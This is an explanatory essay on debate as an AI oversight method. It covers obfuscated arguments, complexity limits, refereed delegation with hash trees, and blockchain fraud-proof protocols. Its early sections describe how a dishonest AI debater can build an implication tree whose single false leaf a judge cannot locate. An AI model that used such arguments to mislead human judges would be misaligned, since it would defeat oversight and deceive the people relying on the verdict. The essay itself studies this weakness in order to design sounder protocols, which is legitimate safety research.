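In the comments, a reader objected that the fresh copy of $A$ could answer "I don't know". For that to count against $A$, the judge would need to know that the new problem is about as hard as the original. The reply was that nobody on the project knew how to formalize this similarity in a useful way.

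### A tree with exactly one false leaf

Barnes and Christiano also gave an example in formal logic that doesn't depend on factoring. It uses implications. "$A \Rightarrow F$" means "if $A$, then $F$", and is false only when $A$ is true and $F$ is false. (In this example the letters are claims, not debaters.)

Let $F$ be a false claim, such as "this change to the code opens no security hole". The dishonest debater picks another claim $A$ that seems about 50% likely to be true, such as "the parser rejects every malformed header". It then defends $F$ with two subclaims:

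1. $A$
2. $A \Rightarrow F$

If the parser accepts some malformed header, subclaim 1 is false. If it rejects them all, subclaim 2 is false, because the security hole exists anyway. Exactly one of the two is false, and which one depends on $A$.

Next, the debater picks claims $B$ and $C$, also about 50% likely, and splits both subclaims:

- 1.1: $B \Rightarrow A$
- 1.2: $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$
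- 2.1: $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$
- 2.2: $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$

With $F$ false, there are eight combinations of truth values for $A$, $B$ and $C$:

| $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | true | **false** | true | true |
| false | false | true | true | **false** | true | true |
| false | true | false | **false** | true | true | true |
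| false | true | true | **false** | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true | true | **false** |
| true | false | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| true | true | false | true | true | true | **false** |
| true | true | true | true | true | **false** | true |

Each row has exactly one false leaf, and each leaf is false in two of the eight rows. If all the rows are equally likely, each leaf has a 1 in 4 chance of being the false one.

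The debater can repeat this pattern at any depth, splitting a claim $X$ by choosing a new claim $B$ and writing $B \Rightarrow X$ and $(B \Rightarrow X) \Rightarrow X$. These are logically equivalent to "$X$ or not $B$" and "$X$ or $B$". If $X$ is true, both are true, so a true claim never produces a false leaf. If $X$ is false, exactly one is false, the first if $B$ is true and the second if $B$ is false. The debater doesn't use the simpler split into $B$ and $B \Rightarrow X$ below the root because defending a true $X$ with a false $B$ would then add another false leaf, making the argument easier to refute.

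At depth 10 the tree has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves. If the chosen claims are independent and each is 50% likely to be true, any given leaf has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one.

### Why a large tree is not enough

An opponent who knows which of the chosen claims are true can find the false leaf without guessing. In the tree above, it first checks whether $A$ is true. If so, the flaw lies under subclaim 2, and the truth of $C$ shows which leaf is false. If $A$ is false, the opponent checks $B$ instead. At depth 10, the dishonest debater has to choose 1,023 claims to build the whole tree, but the opponent only has to decide whether ten of them are true. At depth 20, the tree has over a million leaves, and the opponent has to decide 20 claims.

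This kind of search is well known in complexity theory. When $F$ is false, no combination of truth values can make all the leaves true, so the leaves together form an unsatisfiable formula. The search problem for such a formula is to find a condition that a given combination breaks. *Separations in Proof Complexity and TFNP* (2022) treats these formulas as the standard examples of total search problems and measures difficulty by how many values a procedure looks up. The implication tree is easy by that measure, because a procedure that can look up any truth value in one step finds the false leaf in $d$ steps.

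So obfuscation needs both a large tree and decisions along the path that are hard for the opponent. If the chosen claims were about the dates of entries in a log, the opponent could look up ten entries and win. Partial knowledge also helps a lot. An opponent who makes each of the ten decisions correctly with 90% probability, independently, would reach the flaw in about 35% of debates, compared with 0.1% for one who guesses.

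The factoring tree has the same structure. It has far fewer decisions (1,024) than leaves, and all of the difficulty lies in making those decisions. Each one is trivial for whoever multiplied the two primes to create $N$. The same tree can therefore be an obfuscated argument for one debater while another can easily find its flaw. Flaws are usually easy to find in disputes about an ordinary computation, because a debater who can rerun the program can see which half contains the error.

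To build such arguments in ordinary language, Barnes and Christiano suggest choosing a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge assumes it is true. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything, without ever having to know which of its subclaims are false.

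They built trees of this kind for physics problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They reported that it was unclear at the early branch points which half contained the mistake, and that they saw no easy way to find it except by checking every node. This is some evidence that the decisions can be hard outside cryptography, but it rests largely on their own judgement. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

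A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* was more optimistic. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many leaves, which is easy with prime numbers. It may be difficult in other subjects, and perhaps people could learn to recognize which ones. A reply added that weaker obfuscation is common in tasks such as finding the best option, where a debater knows that more work might turn up a better answer. For most of these tasks, the judge could give one side more computation and see whether the answer changes. That doesn't help with factoring, because a debater can do an enormous amount of work without visible progress before it finds a factor.

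## What the judge can conclude when neither debater can find the flaw

In the software example, suppose the reviewer says, "One of these steps is wrong, but I can't tell which." An honest reviewer may have to say this about an obfuscated argument for code with a security hole, but a dishonest reviewer can say it about a long, entirely correct argument for secure code. Barnes and Christiano could see no reliable way for the judge to decide whether to believe the reviewer.

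### Two arguments that look alike

The conditions that Barnes and Christiano give for the two cases nearly mirror each other:

| | Obfuscated argument | True argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | wrong, and both debaters know it | correct, and both debaters know it |
| Sensitivity | a few flaws make it invalid | a few flaws would make it invalid |
| Size | too large to find a flaw by naive search | too large to find a flaw by random search, if it had a few |
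| Who attacks it | the honest debater | the dishonest debater |
| The attack | "some step is probably wrong, but I can't say which" | the same |
| A step the judge checks | almost always correct | always correct |

They also require that the honest debater can't convince the judge that the other side should be able to point to a flaw if there is one. This may be because the claim is false, because the honest debater doesn't know whether it is true, or because the honest debater knows it from long experience and can't pass that experience on.

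The extra condition is needed because a debate follows only one path through the tree. Barnes told Filan that a transcript shouldn't convince a judge by itself, but only on the assumption that the debaters would have played well everywhere else. A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Let $p$ be the probability that a debate exposes a flaw when the argument is false. If the judge starts out undecided and no flaw appears, Bayes' rule gives

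$$P(\text{argument is true} \mid \text{no flaw found}) = \frac{1}{2-p}.$$

If an opponent who finds nine flaws in ten ($p = 0.9$) finds none, a judge who started at 50% can be 91% confident that the argument is sound. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that against an obfuscated argument the opponent can do no better than guess at random. In a tree of width 3 and depth 20 with one false leaf, an opponent who checks 1,000 random leaves has a probability of only $p \approx 1/3{,}500{,}000$ of finding it. If the opponent finds nothing, the judge ends up 50.000007% confident. For the judge to reach 90%, the opponent would have to check about 3.1 billion leaves, or eight ninths of the total.

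If a sound argument and a flawed one look the same except for the flaw, the judge's verdicts on them can differ only when the debate finds the flaw. Under any rule for awarding the win, the probabilities of accepting the two arguments therefore differ by at most $p$, the probability of finding the flaw. A debate protocol needs a fixed gap between these probabilities, and to reach it the judge would have to repeat the debate until it had checked about as many leaves as the tree contains.

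A judge who sides with the defender whenever no flaw appears will accept obfuscated arguments, and one who sides with the attacker will reject true ones. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025, revised 2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose to reject true arguments that are too sensitive to small errors, because their protocol can't distinguish them from false ones. Declaring a draw is no better. Barnes told Filan she worried as much about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about them winning, since debates that always end in a draw are useless.

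Barnes and Christiano describe two kinds of argument that the judge could accept when neither debater can find a flaw. The argument could be small enough to search, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it had many flaws. If a false argument had to have errors in at least 1% of its leaves, a judge who started at 50% confidence would reach 90% after checking 219 random leaves and finding no errors, however large the tree. They believed that many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

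They also found that honest arguments about their physics problems were long and fragile. They drew two partial trees for honest arguments, which already contained about 30 claims with less than half of each tree expanded. At the leaves, the debaters' largest disagreement was roughly 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably too much to ask. Such small differences matter because they multiply. An argument with 30 independent steps has a 74% chance of being entirely correct if each step is 99% likely, but only 29% if each is 96% likely.

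The problem also arises in iterated amplification, where a model learns to imitate a person who can pass subquestions to earlier versions of the model. According to a reply in the comments on Barnes and Christiano's post, an obfuscated argument then corresponds to splitting a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. This split may look the same as a good one unless someone unpacks the whole tree of subquestions.

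### Penalizing arguments that look suspicious

Perhaps the judge could learn to recognise obfuscated arguments and penalise them. In the interview with Filan, Barnes suggested similar defences against manipulative rhetoric, such as monitors who watch for anything suspicious and bans on certain styles of argument.

Barnes and Christiano considered two possible warning signs of an obfuscated argument, but honest arguments can show both. The first is that the argument differs from the reasons that led the debater to its belief. An honest debater may also have to build a different argument for the debate if it reached its answer through shortcuts and intuitions that the judge doesn't share. The second is that the argument is long, complicated and conjunctive, but so were the honest arguments about physics. Barnes and Christiano also point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect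 proofs for years.

A reader proposed letting the honest debater start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. According to the reply, this is the obvious next step, but it might fail because an obfuscated argument only has to look normal to the judge. An expert who has worked through many physics problems may find the argument suspicious because the calculation is set up in a way that feels messy. The expert may well be right, but can't turn that feeling into steps that a layperson could check.

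This problem is more serious when the judge knows less about the subject. Barnes told Filan that she might notice something odd in a debate about mechanics, where arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces, but that in a debate about quantum physics she would have no idea which strategies were reasonable.

She also described how a model would have to defend an intuition learned in training. It could give a figure for how well a rule of thumb had worked on each half of its training data, and invite its opponent to challenge whichever figure was wrong. The debaters could keep halving the data until they reached single examples. But an efficient model won't have kept a record of how the rule performed on each example, so neither debater would know which half to pick. Even if the claim were true, the honest debater would be unable to defend it.

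The evidence for this reply is limited. Barnes told Filan that her group had only written some such arguments, reviewed them, and judged that a person could get good at producing them with practice.

### Why the limit is MA

If the judge has to check nearly every step, a clever debate gains little. Barnes and Christiano note that both debaters could instead write out their entire arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human could look for errors in them. This is the structure of MA, where Merlin provides a witness (here, the written argument) and Arthur checks it. Debaters in P run in polynomial time, so they can write only polynomially many steps. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that if the debaters are in P, "we can only trust conclusions in MA".

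A reader asked whether the debaters could write detailed arguments in advance and then quote short passages from each other's. The reply was that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. But it takes time proportional to the length of the argument, so it gives MA rather than the PSPACE of the original theorem.

Barnes and Christiano thought the limit to MA had caused serious problems in their experiments with people. Experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument with checkable steps that would make a layperson 90% confident too.

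Even a polynomial-length argument may be too long for a model to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a model that has learned a rule of thumb from its training data and can use it to answer a question quickly, while the argument that humans could check is about as long as the data itself.

### Playing the honest strategies against each other

Barnes and Christiano offer the MA limit as an analogy, without proof. For debate protocols as defined in the first section, the limit follows from extending the argument that a judge could run two polynomial-time honest strategies against each other.

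Suppose the honest $A$ receives a witness $w$ when the answer is "yes", and $A$, $B$ and $V$ all run in polynomial time with access to the judge oracle. Let $C^O(x, w)$ be the program that simulates the debate between $A$, given $w$, and the honest $B$, then outputs $V$'s verdict.

- If $x \in L$, there is a witness with which $A$ beats every opponent with probability at least $c$. That includes the honest $B$, so $C$ accepts with probability at least $c$.
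- If $x \notin L$, then $A$ holding any string $w$ is just one of the strategies that an opponent could use. The honest $B$ limits it to a probability of at most $s$, so $C$ accepts with at most that probability.

So $C$ is a polynomial-time checker with a fixed gap, and $L$ is in $\mathrm{MA}^O$. If nothing in the debate is random, $L$ is in $\mathrm{NP}^O$. If $A$ needs no witness, the program can decide the question by itself, perhaps using coin tosses. BPP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can decide using coin tosses, with a small chance of error.

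The same limit applies to proofs with a single prover. Goldreich's *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (2018) surveys proofs in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in almost linear time, roughly proportional to the length $n$ of the question. *Simple Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems for Locally-Characterizable Sets* points out that such proofs exist only for problems in BPP, which a polynomial-time verifier could decide alone. The benefit of the prover is that it saves the verifier time. For a question of a million bits, a verifier that takes time proportional to $n$ needs about a million steps, while solving the problem directly in $n^3$ steps would take $10^{18}$.

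Debate mainly reduces the number of human judgements needed. A judge who ran $C$ without trusting the debaters' predictions of $O$ would have to ask a person each time $C$ queried $O$, perhaps a million times for a long argument. With the protocols in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge can reach the same verdict using a number of queries that doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

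So debate between polynomial-time debaters doesn't enlarge the class of questions that one can decide. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the simulation assumes that someone already has the honest strategies, whereas a developer uses debate to train systems towards them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* therefore requires supervision to create the same training incentives as unlimited human judgement would.

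A witness extends what the judge can learn. In the wedding example, if $A$ has a peaceful seating plan, a debate can establish that it works, however hard the plan was to find. But this gain comes from the plan rather than the debate, since a clerk with the plan, a list of the quarrels and enough time could also check it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues end their 2023 paper by asking whether some model of debate could give honest debaters efficient strategies for questions that have no polynomial-length transcript a human could check. The simulation rules this out if the debaters' only source of knowledge is $O$, because a record of the simulated debate is such a transcript. A model that allows this has to change an assumption, for example by adding the second oracle from the previous section. The judge can't query that oracle, so they can't run the simulation.

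### Matching the verdict of the full argument

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, express the worry in a third way. A safety case is a developer's argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They need to show that debate training makes the agent's answers mostly correct, but people can't check many of those answers directly, which is why they use debate.

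They therefore compare debate with a hypothetical computation called $M$ (unrelated to the aggregator $M$ in the previous section). It produces every possible argument and counterargument, follows each one to the end, and asks simulated human judges about every path. It would be far too expensive to run. The safety case then needs two claims:

- When the debaters play close to optimally, debate gives the same answers as a slightly perturbed version of $M$.
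- For most tasks, every slightly perturbed version of $M$ gives true answers.

Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players follows only one line of play but is still evidence about which moves were best. An obfuscated argument undermines that evidence because the attacker can't tell which line to follow. A debate guided by guesses would almost always miss the one false leaf among 3.5 billion, while $M$ would reach it and reject the argument.

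The first claim therefore fails when an argument is obfuscated. A judge who rejected every such argument would agree with $M$ about the false ones but disagree about the true ones. Buhl and colleagues want the safety case to include a proof that the protocol approximates $M$, whichever protocol the developer uses.

Unlike the comparison of two arguments, this version doesn't depend on what the debaters know or how the argument looks to the judge. It also separates failures of the protocol from failures of human judgement. Irving makes the same distinction and warns that systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe, whether or not debate matches it.

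The second claim also has gaps. Buhl and colleagues did not yet know how to show that small perturbations leave $M$'s answers unchanged, and they left the space for that evidence blank. They also note that $M$ may accept a false conclusion if a term changes its meaning between subclaims. For example, "the parser" might mean the old version of the code in one subclaim and the new version in another. Each leaf can then look correct to the person judging it even though the whole argument is invalid. A debate that matched $M$ perfectly would reach the same false conclusion.

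## Refereed delegation: locating an error by repeated halving

When two parties dispute the output of a fixed program, an honest party with enough computing power to run the program can always find the flaw. Suppose an engineer needs the result of a long simulation that her laptop is too slow to run. She sends the program and its input to two cloud servers owned by different companies, and they return different results. She has no reason to trust one company over the other.

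Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed how the laptop can work out which result is correct, as long as at least one server is honest, in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011). Such protocols take their name from the journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). The laptop is the client and corresponds to the judge in debate, and the servers correspond to the debaters.

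Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) trace the idea of competing provers in *Refereed Learning* to work by Feige and colleagues from 1988 and 1997. In the 1997 paper, *Making games short*, Feige and Kilian studied provers with unlimited computing power who argue against each other before an efficient judge. Li and colleagues note that each prover in this model communicates privately with the judge. Nehab and Teixeira (2022) write in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* that collision-resistant hash functions later made these private channels unnecessary.

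### Hash trees

The client has to compare the servers' work at intermediate points, but a machine's state includes its whole memory, which may be many gigabytes. Each server therefore sends a short fingerprint of the state instead. The halving argument for PSPACE had the same difficulty with long states, which cross-examination solved by questioning saved copies of a debater.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, for example one of 256 bits. Decentralized Thoughts (2020) defines a hash function as collision resistant if no feasible computation can find two different inputs with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible inputs than hashes. Obfuscated arguments are possible because a flaw can exist but be infeasible to find. The protocol relies on the same kind of difficulty, but here it hinders the liar.

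With a single hash of the whole memory, the client could compare two states but would need the entire memory to check one word of it. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. Take eight files $f_1, \ldots, f_8$ and a hash function $H$. Hash each file to get $h_1, \ldots, h_8$, then hash these in neighbouring pairs to get four new hashes, and continue until one is left, called the root. To prove that $f_6$ is the sixth file, a server sends it with three other hashes: $h_5$, the hash $h_{78}$ above files 7 and 8, and the hash $h_{1234}$ above the first four. The client computes

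$$h_{56} = H(h_5, H(f_6)), \qquad h_{5678} = H(h_{56}, h_{78}), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{1234}, h_{5678}),$$

and compares the result with the root it already has. If a server could make two different files pass this test in the same position, then somewhere on the way up two different inputs would have the same hash, and the server would have found a collision. The root therefore commits the server to all eight files.

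Nehab and Teixeira build such a tree over the words in a machine's state and call its root the state hash. For a memory of $2^{30}$ words, the proof for one word contains 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte in total. If an instruction changes that word, the client can use the same 30 hashes to compute the new state hash, so it can execute the instruction without having the full memory.

### The dispute, step by step

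Let $t$ be the number of steps in the computation. In Nehab and Teixeira's account, the two-server protocol works as follows:

1. Both servers run the program and send the client the hash of the final state. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result, since one of the servers is honest.
2. If they differ, the client sets $u = 0$ and $v = t$. The servers agree on the state after $u$ steps, which is just the starting state, and disagree on the state after $v$ steps.
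3. The client asks both servers for the state hash at the midpoint $m$ between $u$ and $v$. If the two hashes match, $m$ becomes the new $u$; otherwise it becomes the new $v$. The client repeats this until $v = u + 1$.
4. The client asks one server for the words that the disputed instruction reads or writes, with their proofs. It checks them against the agreed state hash, executes the instruction, and computes the next state hash. If this matches what that server claimed, that server wins. Otherwise the other one does.

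Suppose the simulation takes $2^{30}$ steps, which is 1,073,741,824. The lying server changes one number in memory at step 700,000,000 and then carries on correctly, so that every later state is wrong. The search goes like this:

| Round | Midpoint | State hashes | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 536,870,912 | match | 536,870,912 to 1,073,741,824 |
| 2 | 805,306,368 | differ | 536,870,912 to 805,306,368 |
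| 3 | 671,088,640 | match | 671,088,640 to 805,306,368 |
| 4 | 738,197,504 | differ | 671,088,640 to 738,197,504 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 30 | 699,999,999 | match | 699,999,999 to 700,000,000 |

The client then executes step 700,000,000 itself and sees which server is right. With 32-byte hashes, the servers have sent about 2 kilobytes for the search. If the disputed instruction touches four words in a memory of $2^{30}$ words, the proofs add about 4 kilobytes.

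The client always keeps an interval where the servers agree at the start and disagree at the end, so no choice of midpoint answers helps the lying server, not even hashes of states that never existed. One server is honest, so the state both agree on is correct, and executing one more step from it gives the honest server's next state. If the client asks the liar for the memory contents, the liar either sends the real ones, which lead to the honest server's state, or sends something that fails the check.

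*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) also describes how the client can use fewer rounds by cutting the interval into more than two parts. With $c$ parts, the search takes $\log t / \log c$ rounds. In the example, 32 parts would reduce 30 rounds to 6, but each server would send 31 hashes per round instead of one.

### Committing to the whole run

In the protocol above, the servers commit only to their final states in advance and supply the other hashes on request. As a result, the client doesn't always find the first wrong step. A liar's states could go wrong, return to the correct ones before the midpoint, and go wrong again later. The hashes at the midpoint would match, so the client would move past the first error. It would still end up at a wrong step, and any wrong step is enough.

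Nehab and Teixeira propose a stronger commitment. Each server builds a second hash tree, whose leaves are the state hashes after every step, and sends its root at the start. The client then works down the two servers' trees together. At each level it compares the left branches, following them if they differ and taking the right branches otherwise. Since the hash of a left branch depends on every state under it, this search always reaches the first difference. But it requires more computation from the servers, because they have to hash the state after every step.

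The stronger commitment is useful when there are many servers. With $p$ servers, the original method searches for a step where the remaining servers stop agreeing, eliminates those whose step is wrong, and starts again. The honest server may need to go through as many as $p$ searches. In a knockout tournament, it would play only about $\log_2 p$ matches, or 10 instead of 1,000 for a thousand servers. But a dishonest server could claim the correct final result, join the honest server's side, and then lose on purpose by giving a false midpoint. If every server has committed to its whole run, the client can check each midpoint against the root and reject the false one.

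### Costs and assumptions

In their 2011 paper, Canetti and colleagues prove that any efficiently computable function has a protocol with logarithmically many rounds, using any collision-resistant family of hash functions. They describe the protocol for Turing machines and adapt it to x86 processors. They built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and tested it on live cloud servers. Blockchain and machine learning projects have since developed their own versions.

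Nehab and Teixeira give the costs in terms of the number of steps $t$, the memory size $s$ and the hash size $k$:

| | Work when the servers disagree |
|---|---|
| Client | $O(k \log t + k \log s)$ |
| Each server | $O(t + ks \log t)$ |

The client's first term is for the search, and the second is for checking the final step. The server has to return to earlier points of the run to compute the midpoint hashes. If it saves the state at the start of the current interval, it reruns at most half of the computation in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on, which adds up to less than one full run. The term $ks \log t$ is the computation needed to hash the whole memory in every round. For a program with a large memory, this hashing can take more computation than running the program. *Specular* (2022) notes that the protocol adds no computation for the client or the servers if the servers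 agree.

The guarantee holds only against dishonest servers with limited computation. A server that could find hash collisions could construct a false memory with the same hash as the agreed state, then show the client an instruction that leads from that memory to the false result. The 2023 definition of debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, however, allows the dishonest side unlimited computation.

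*Refereed delegation of computation* also gives a one-round protocol that needs no such limit. It covers a smaller class of problems, roughly those that many processors could solve very quickly in parallel. At the time, every known one-round protocol with a single server was secure only against liars with limited computing power.

### Why the honest server can find the error

The simulation's transcript has over a billion steps, only one of which is wrong. The honest server finds that step every time, while a random check would almost never find it.

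It can do so because the program and the input determine every state of the run, so there is only one correct transcript, which the honest server has computed. If another server claims a different result, the two transcripts start in the same state and end in different ones, so at some step they must go from agreement to disagreement. Each branch of the search depends only on whether two hashes are equal, so the honest server never has to understand why the liar's result is wrong or guess where the liar made the change.

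The factoring example shows how much this matters. Suppose a server claims that 91 is prime. In the debate over intervals, its opponent had to know a factor to refute this. With refereed delegation, the client chooses the program in advance. Here it chooses Fermat's test, so both servers compute the remainder of $2^{90}$ divided by 91, which is 1 if 91 is prime. Each step of the program squares the previous remainder, doubles the result if the exponent requires it, and takes the remainder again:

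| Steps completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2 | $2^1$ | $2^2$ | $2^5$ | $2^{11}$ | $2^{22}$ | $2^{45}$ | $2^{90}$ |
| Honest server | 2 | 4 | 32 | 46 | 23 | 57 | 64 |
| Lying server | 2 | 4 | 32 | 46 | 23 | 27 | 1 |

The servers agree after three steps and after four, but disagree after five, so the client checks the fifth step. It squares 23, doubles the result to get 1,058, and divides by 91, which leaves a remainder of 57. The honest server wins without using the factorization $91 = 7 \times 13$. For RSA-2048, the same program has about 2,000 steps, and the search takes 11 rounds. Both servers can easily run the program, although neither can factor the number.

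Halving helps only if the honest side can do the disputed computation. The debate about counting primes also halved its range in every round, but no debater could compute the counts. The same limit applies in *Refereed Learning*, by Canetti and colleagues, where a client uses two provers to decide which of two machine learning models is more accurate. One of their tools adds up a function's values over all inputs of $d$ bits. In each round, one prover states the total for each half of the remaining inputs, and the other picks a half with a false total. After $d$ rounds, a single input is left for the client to check. With $d = 100$, the search takes only 100 rounds, but an honest prover may have to evaluate the function on about $10^{30}$ inputs to compute the totals.

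They also prove that no protocol can avoid exponential work in general if the client wants a model whose error is within a fixed factor of the better model's. Suppose each model outputs 1 on one randomly chosen input and 0 on all the others, and the correct function is identical to one of the models. A prover that can only query the models and the function can't tell which model is correct until it queries one of those two inputs. The provers can be efficient in special cases, such as when each model depends on only a few known bits of its input.

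### What free-form debate loses

A debate in ordinary language lacks three properties that make the search work:

- Both sides follow the same program, which the client chose before either of them answered. In a recursive debate, the dishonest debater chooses the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that it can use this freedom to split an easy question into hard ones, as when it replaces a quick primality test with a list of intervals.
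- There is only one correct transcript. Two honest reviewers could give completely different arguments that a pull request is safe, so a difference between two arguments doesn't show that either contains an error. Even ordinary software can lack this property, since two honest servers may add the same decimals in a different order and get slightly different sums. *Verde* (2025), which applies refereed delegation to machine learning, therefore needs a special library to make the computation deterministic.
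- The honest server knows the answer because it carried out the steps in dispute. An honest debater may know it by another route. Suppose the program sorts a list with a slow method, and someone has sorted the same list with a fast one. They know the correct final order, but not what the list should look like halfway through the slow method. They could run the slow method to find out. A reviewer who distrusts some code because of long experience has nothing comparable to run, since that experience doesn't show which of the other side's billions of subclaims is false.

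Doubly-efficient debate has much of this structure. The debaters argue over a written transcript of a fixed procedure, and some of the procedure's steps are human judgements.

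## Dispute protocols in use on blockchains and in machine learning

The largest working systems that settle disputes by repeated halving are on blockchains, where they protect billions of dollars. A blockchain is a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The Ethereum blockchain can also run small programs called smart contracts. Every computer on the network has to repeat each step of a contract, so long computations are too expensive. Users pay for the steps in units called gas, using Ethereum's currency, ether (ETH). An Ethereum contract is in the same position as the engineer's laptop in the previous section.

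### Truebit and the first version of Arbitrum

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* describes Truebit, a 2017 design that lets people pay strangers to run long programs. A "solver" posts a result, and anyone who disagrees can challenge it. The two sides use the many-part search from the previous section to narrow the dispute to a single step, which the Ethereum network then executes. This search can settle a dispute over a billion-step program in six rounds. Anyone who misses a deadline loses, and both sides pay deposits large enough to cover the cost of the dispute.

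In *Arbitrum*, Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues (2018) proposed that the parties to a contract should run it themselves and go to the blockchain only if they disagree. They designed the virtual machine so that checking a single step would take little work. According to *Introducing Arbitrum, a new layer 2 solution*, the proof for one step is always under 500 bytes and usually around 200.

Arbitrum now runs a network of this kind, called an optimistic rollup. Its computers process users' transactions and regularly post a claimed result to Ethereum, which accepts the result if nobody disputes it before a deadline. Users moving money back to Ethereum have to wait until the result is accepted.

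### How pretend allies could delay a dispute

In the protocol that Arbitrum launched in 2020, a defender and a challenger took turns halving the disputed computation, each with limited time on a chess clock. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) explains that each clock needed about a week, because an attacker might be able to keep honest moves off Ethereum for days. One dispute could therefore take two weeks.

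An honest party would win any dispute it took part in, but each party could only be in one dispute at a time. An attacker with $N$ deposits could put one on a false result and the other $N-1$ on the correct result. The attacker could then use those $N-1$ deposits to challenge the false result before any honest party got a turn, and lose each dispute on purpose as slowly as possible. This would take about $2N$ challenge periods, so an attacker with ten deposits could block withdrawals for about 20 weeks. Running all the disputes at once would avoid the delay, but $M$ honest parties facing $N$ attackers would then have to pay for $M \times N$ disputes. Arbitrum instead restricted participation to a list of just over ten well-known parties.

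Arbitrum replaced this protocol with BoLD on 12 February 2025. BoLD uses the stronger commitment from the previous section, which covers the whole history of the computation, so an attacker posing as an ally cannot lose on the honest side's behalf. If one honest party goes offline, another can continue its defence, and a single deposit on the correct history covers them all. A dispute therefore ends within a fixed time, however many attackers take part, as long as the honest side can pay for its moves.

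### BoLD and Optimism today

Optimism, another large rollup, uses a similar system. The table compares the deposits that Arbitrum recommends for its main network with the default settings in Optimism's *Fault proofs reference*. Individual networks can change these defaults.

| | Arbitrum's BoLD | Optimism's fault proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A hash tree over the history of states, at three levels of detail | The network's state after a block; within a disputed block, the machine's state after an instruction |
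| Length of a dispute | Up to 69 halvings | Up to 73 moves |
| Final check on Ethereum | One machine instruction | One machine instruction |
| Deposits | 3,600 ETH to post a result, then 555 and 79 ETH at the finer levels | 0.08 ETH at the top, rising to 60 ETH for the deepest move |
| Time limits | 7 days to start a dispute and up to 7 more to settle it | 3.5 days for each side, with short extensions |

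BoLD uses three levels because nobody could hash all $2^{69}$ states that a dispute might cover. The parties first find the disputed block, then a range of instructions within it, and finally a single instruction. Optimism switches from blocks to instructions after 30 moves. Optimism's *Upgrade 20* introduces a top-level commitment that can cover several networks at the same moment, although each dispute still concerns only one network.

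In Optimism's system, every move requires a deposit, and whoever successfully refutes a claim collects the deposit on it. A dispute that reaches the maximum depth ties up about 691 ETH in deposits, split almost evenly between the two sides. An official called the Guardian can manually cancel a dispute. By default, new networks start with a version that only named parties can use.

### The cost of answering false claims

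Answering one false claim is cheap. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an honest party in BoLD has to post at most about 60 transactions, each using half a million gas. These would cost 3 ETH, or about $6,000, at the gas price and exchange rate Shoup assumes in *Fraud Proof Protocols*. The honest party gets its deposits back at the end.

A rich attacker can make many false claims, however. Suppose the attacker has a budget $T$, each claim needs a deposit $B$, and answering one claim costs $P$. The attacker can then make $T/B$ claims, and the honest side needs at most

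$$C = \frac{T}{B}\,P + B.$$

A larger deposit reduces the number of false claims, but the honest side has to pay it too. The cheapest choice is $B = \sqrt{TP}$, which gives $C = 2\sqrt{TP}$. For an attacker with 3 million ETH and a cost of 1.3 ETH per answer, the honest side needs about 4,000 ETH, so the attacker must spend about 750 times as much as the honest side.

This calculation is for a simplified version of BoLD, where the halving stops at a single block and a cryptographic proof settles the rest. In the version Arbitrum runs, the advantage is much smaller. An attacker who pays a deposit at one level can force the honest side to pay one at the next level, so each level needs a larger deposit than the one below it. Arbitrum estimates that, with very high gas prices, attackers have to spend $6.46 for every dollar defenders spend. Raising this to $1,000 would require a deposit of about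 a million ETH to open a challenge.

*Dave* (2024), a rival to BoLD, makes defence cheaper but slower. According to Shoup, who helped design BoLD, Dave's defence cost grows only with the logarithm of the attacker's budget, but a single false claim can add 1.75 days to the usual week, and eight can add five days. These figures are calculations, not measurements from real attacks.

An attacker might also try to keep the honest party's moves off Ethereum. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* estimates that about 1,000 of the 50,000 blocks in a week come from operators who use the default software to choose transactions. To keep a move out of one of these blocks, the attacker has to fill nearly the whole block with transactions that pay higher fees. The honest party needs to get only about 60 moves through during the week.

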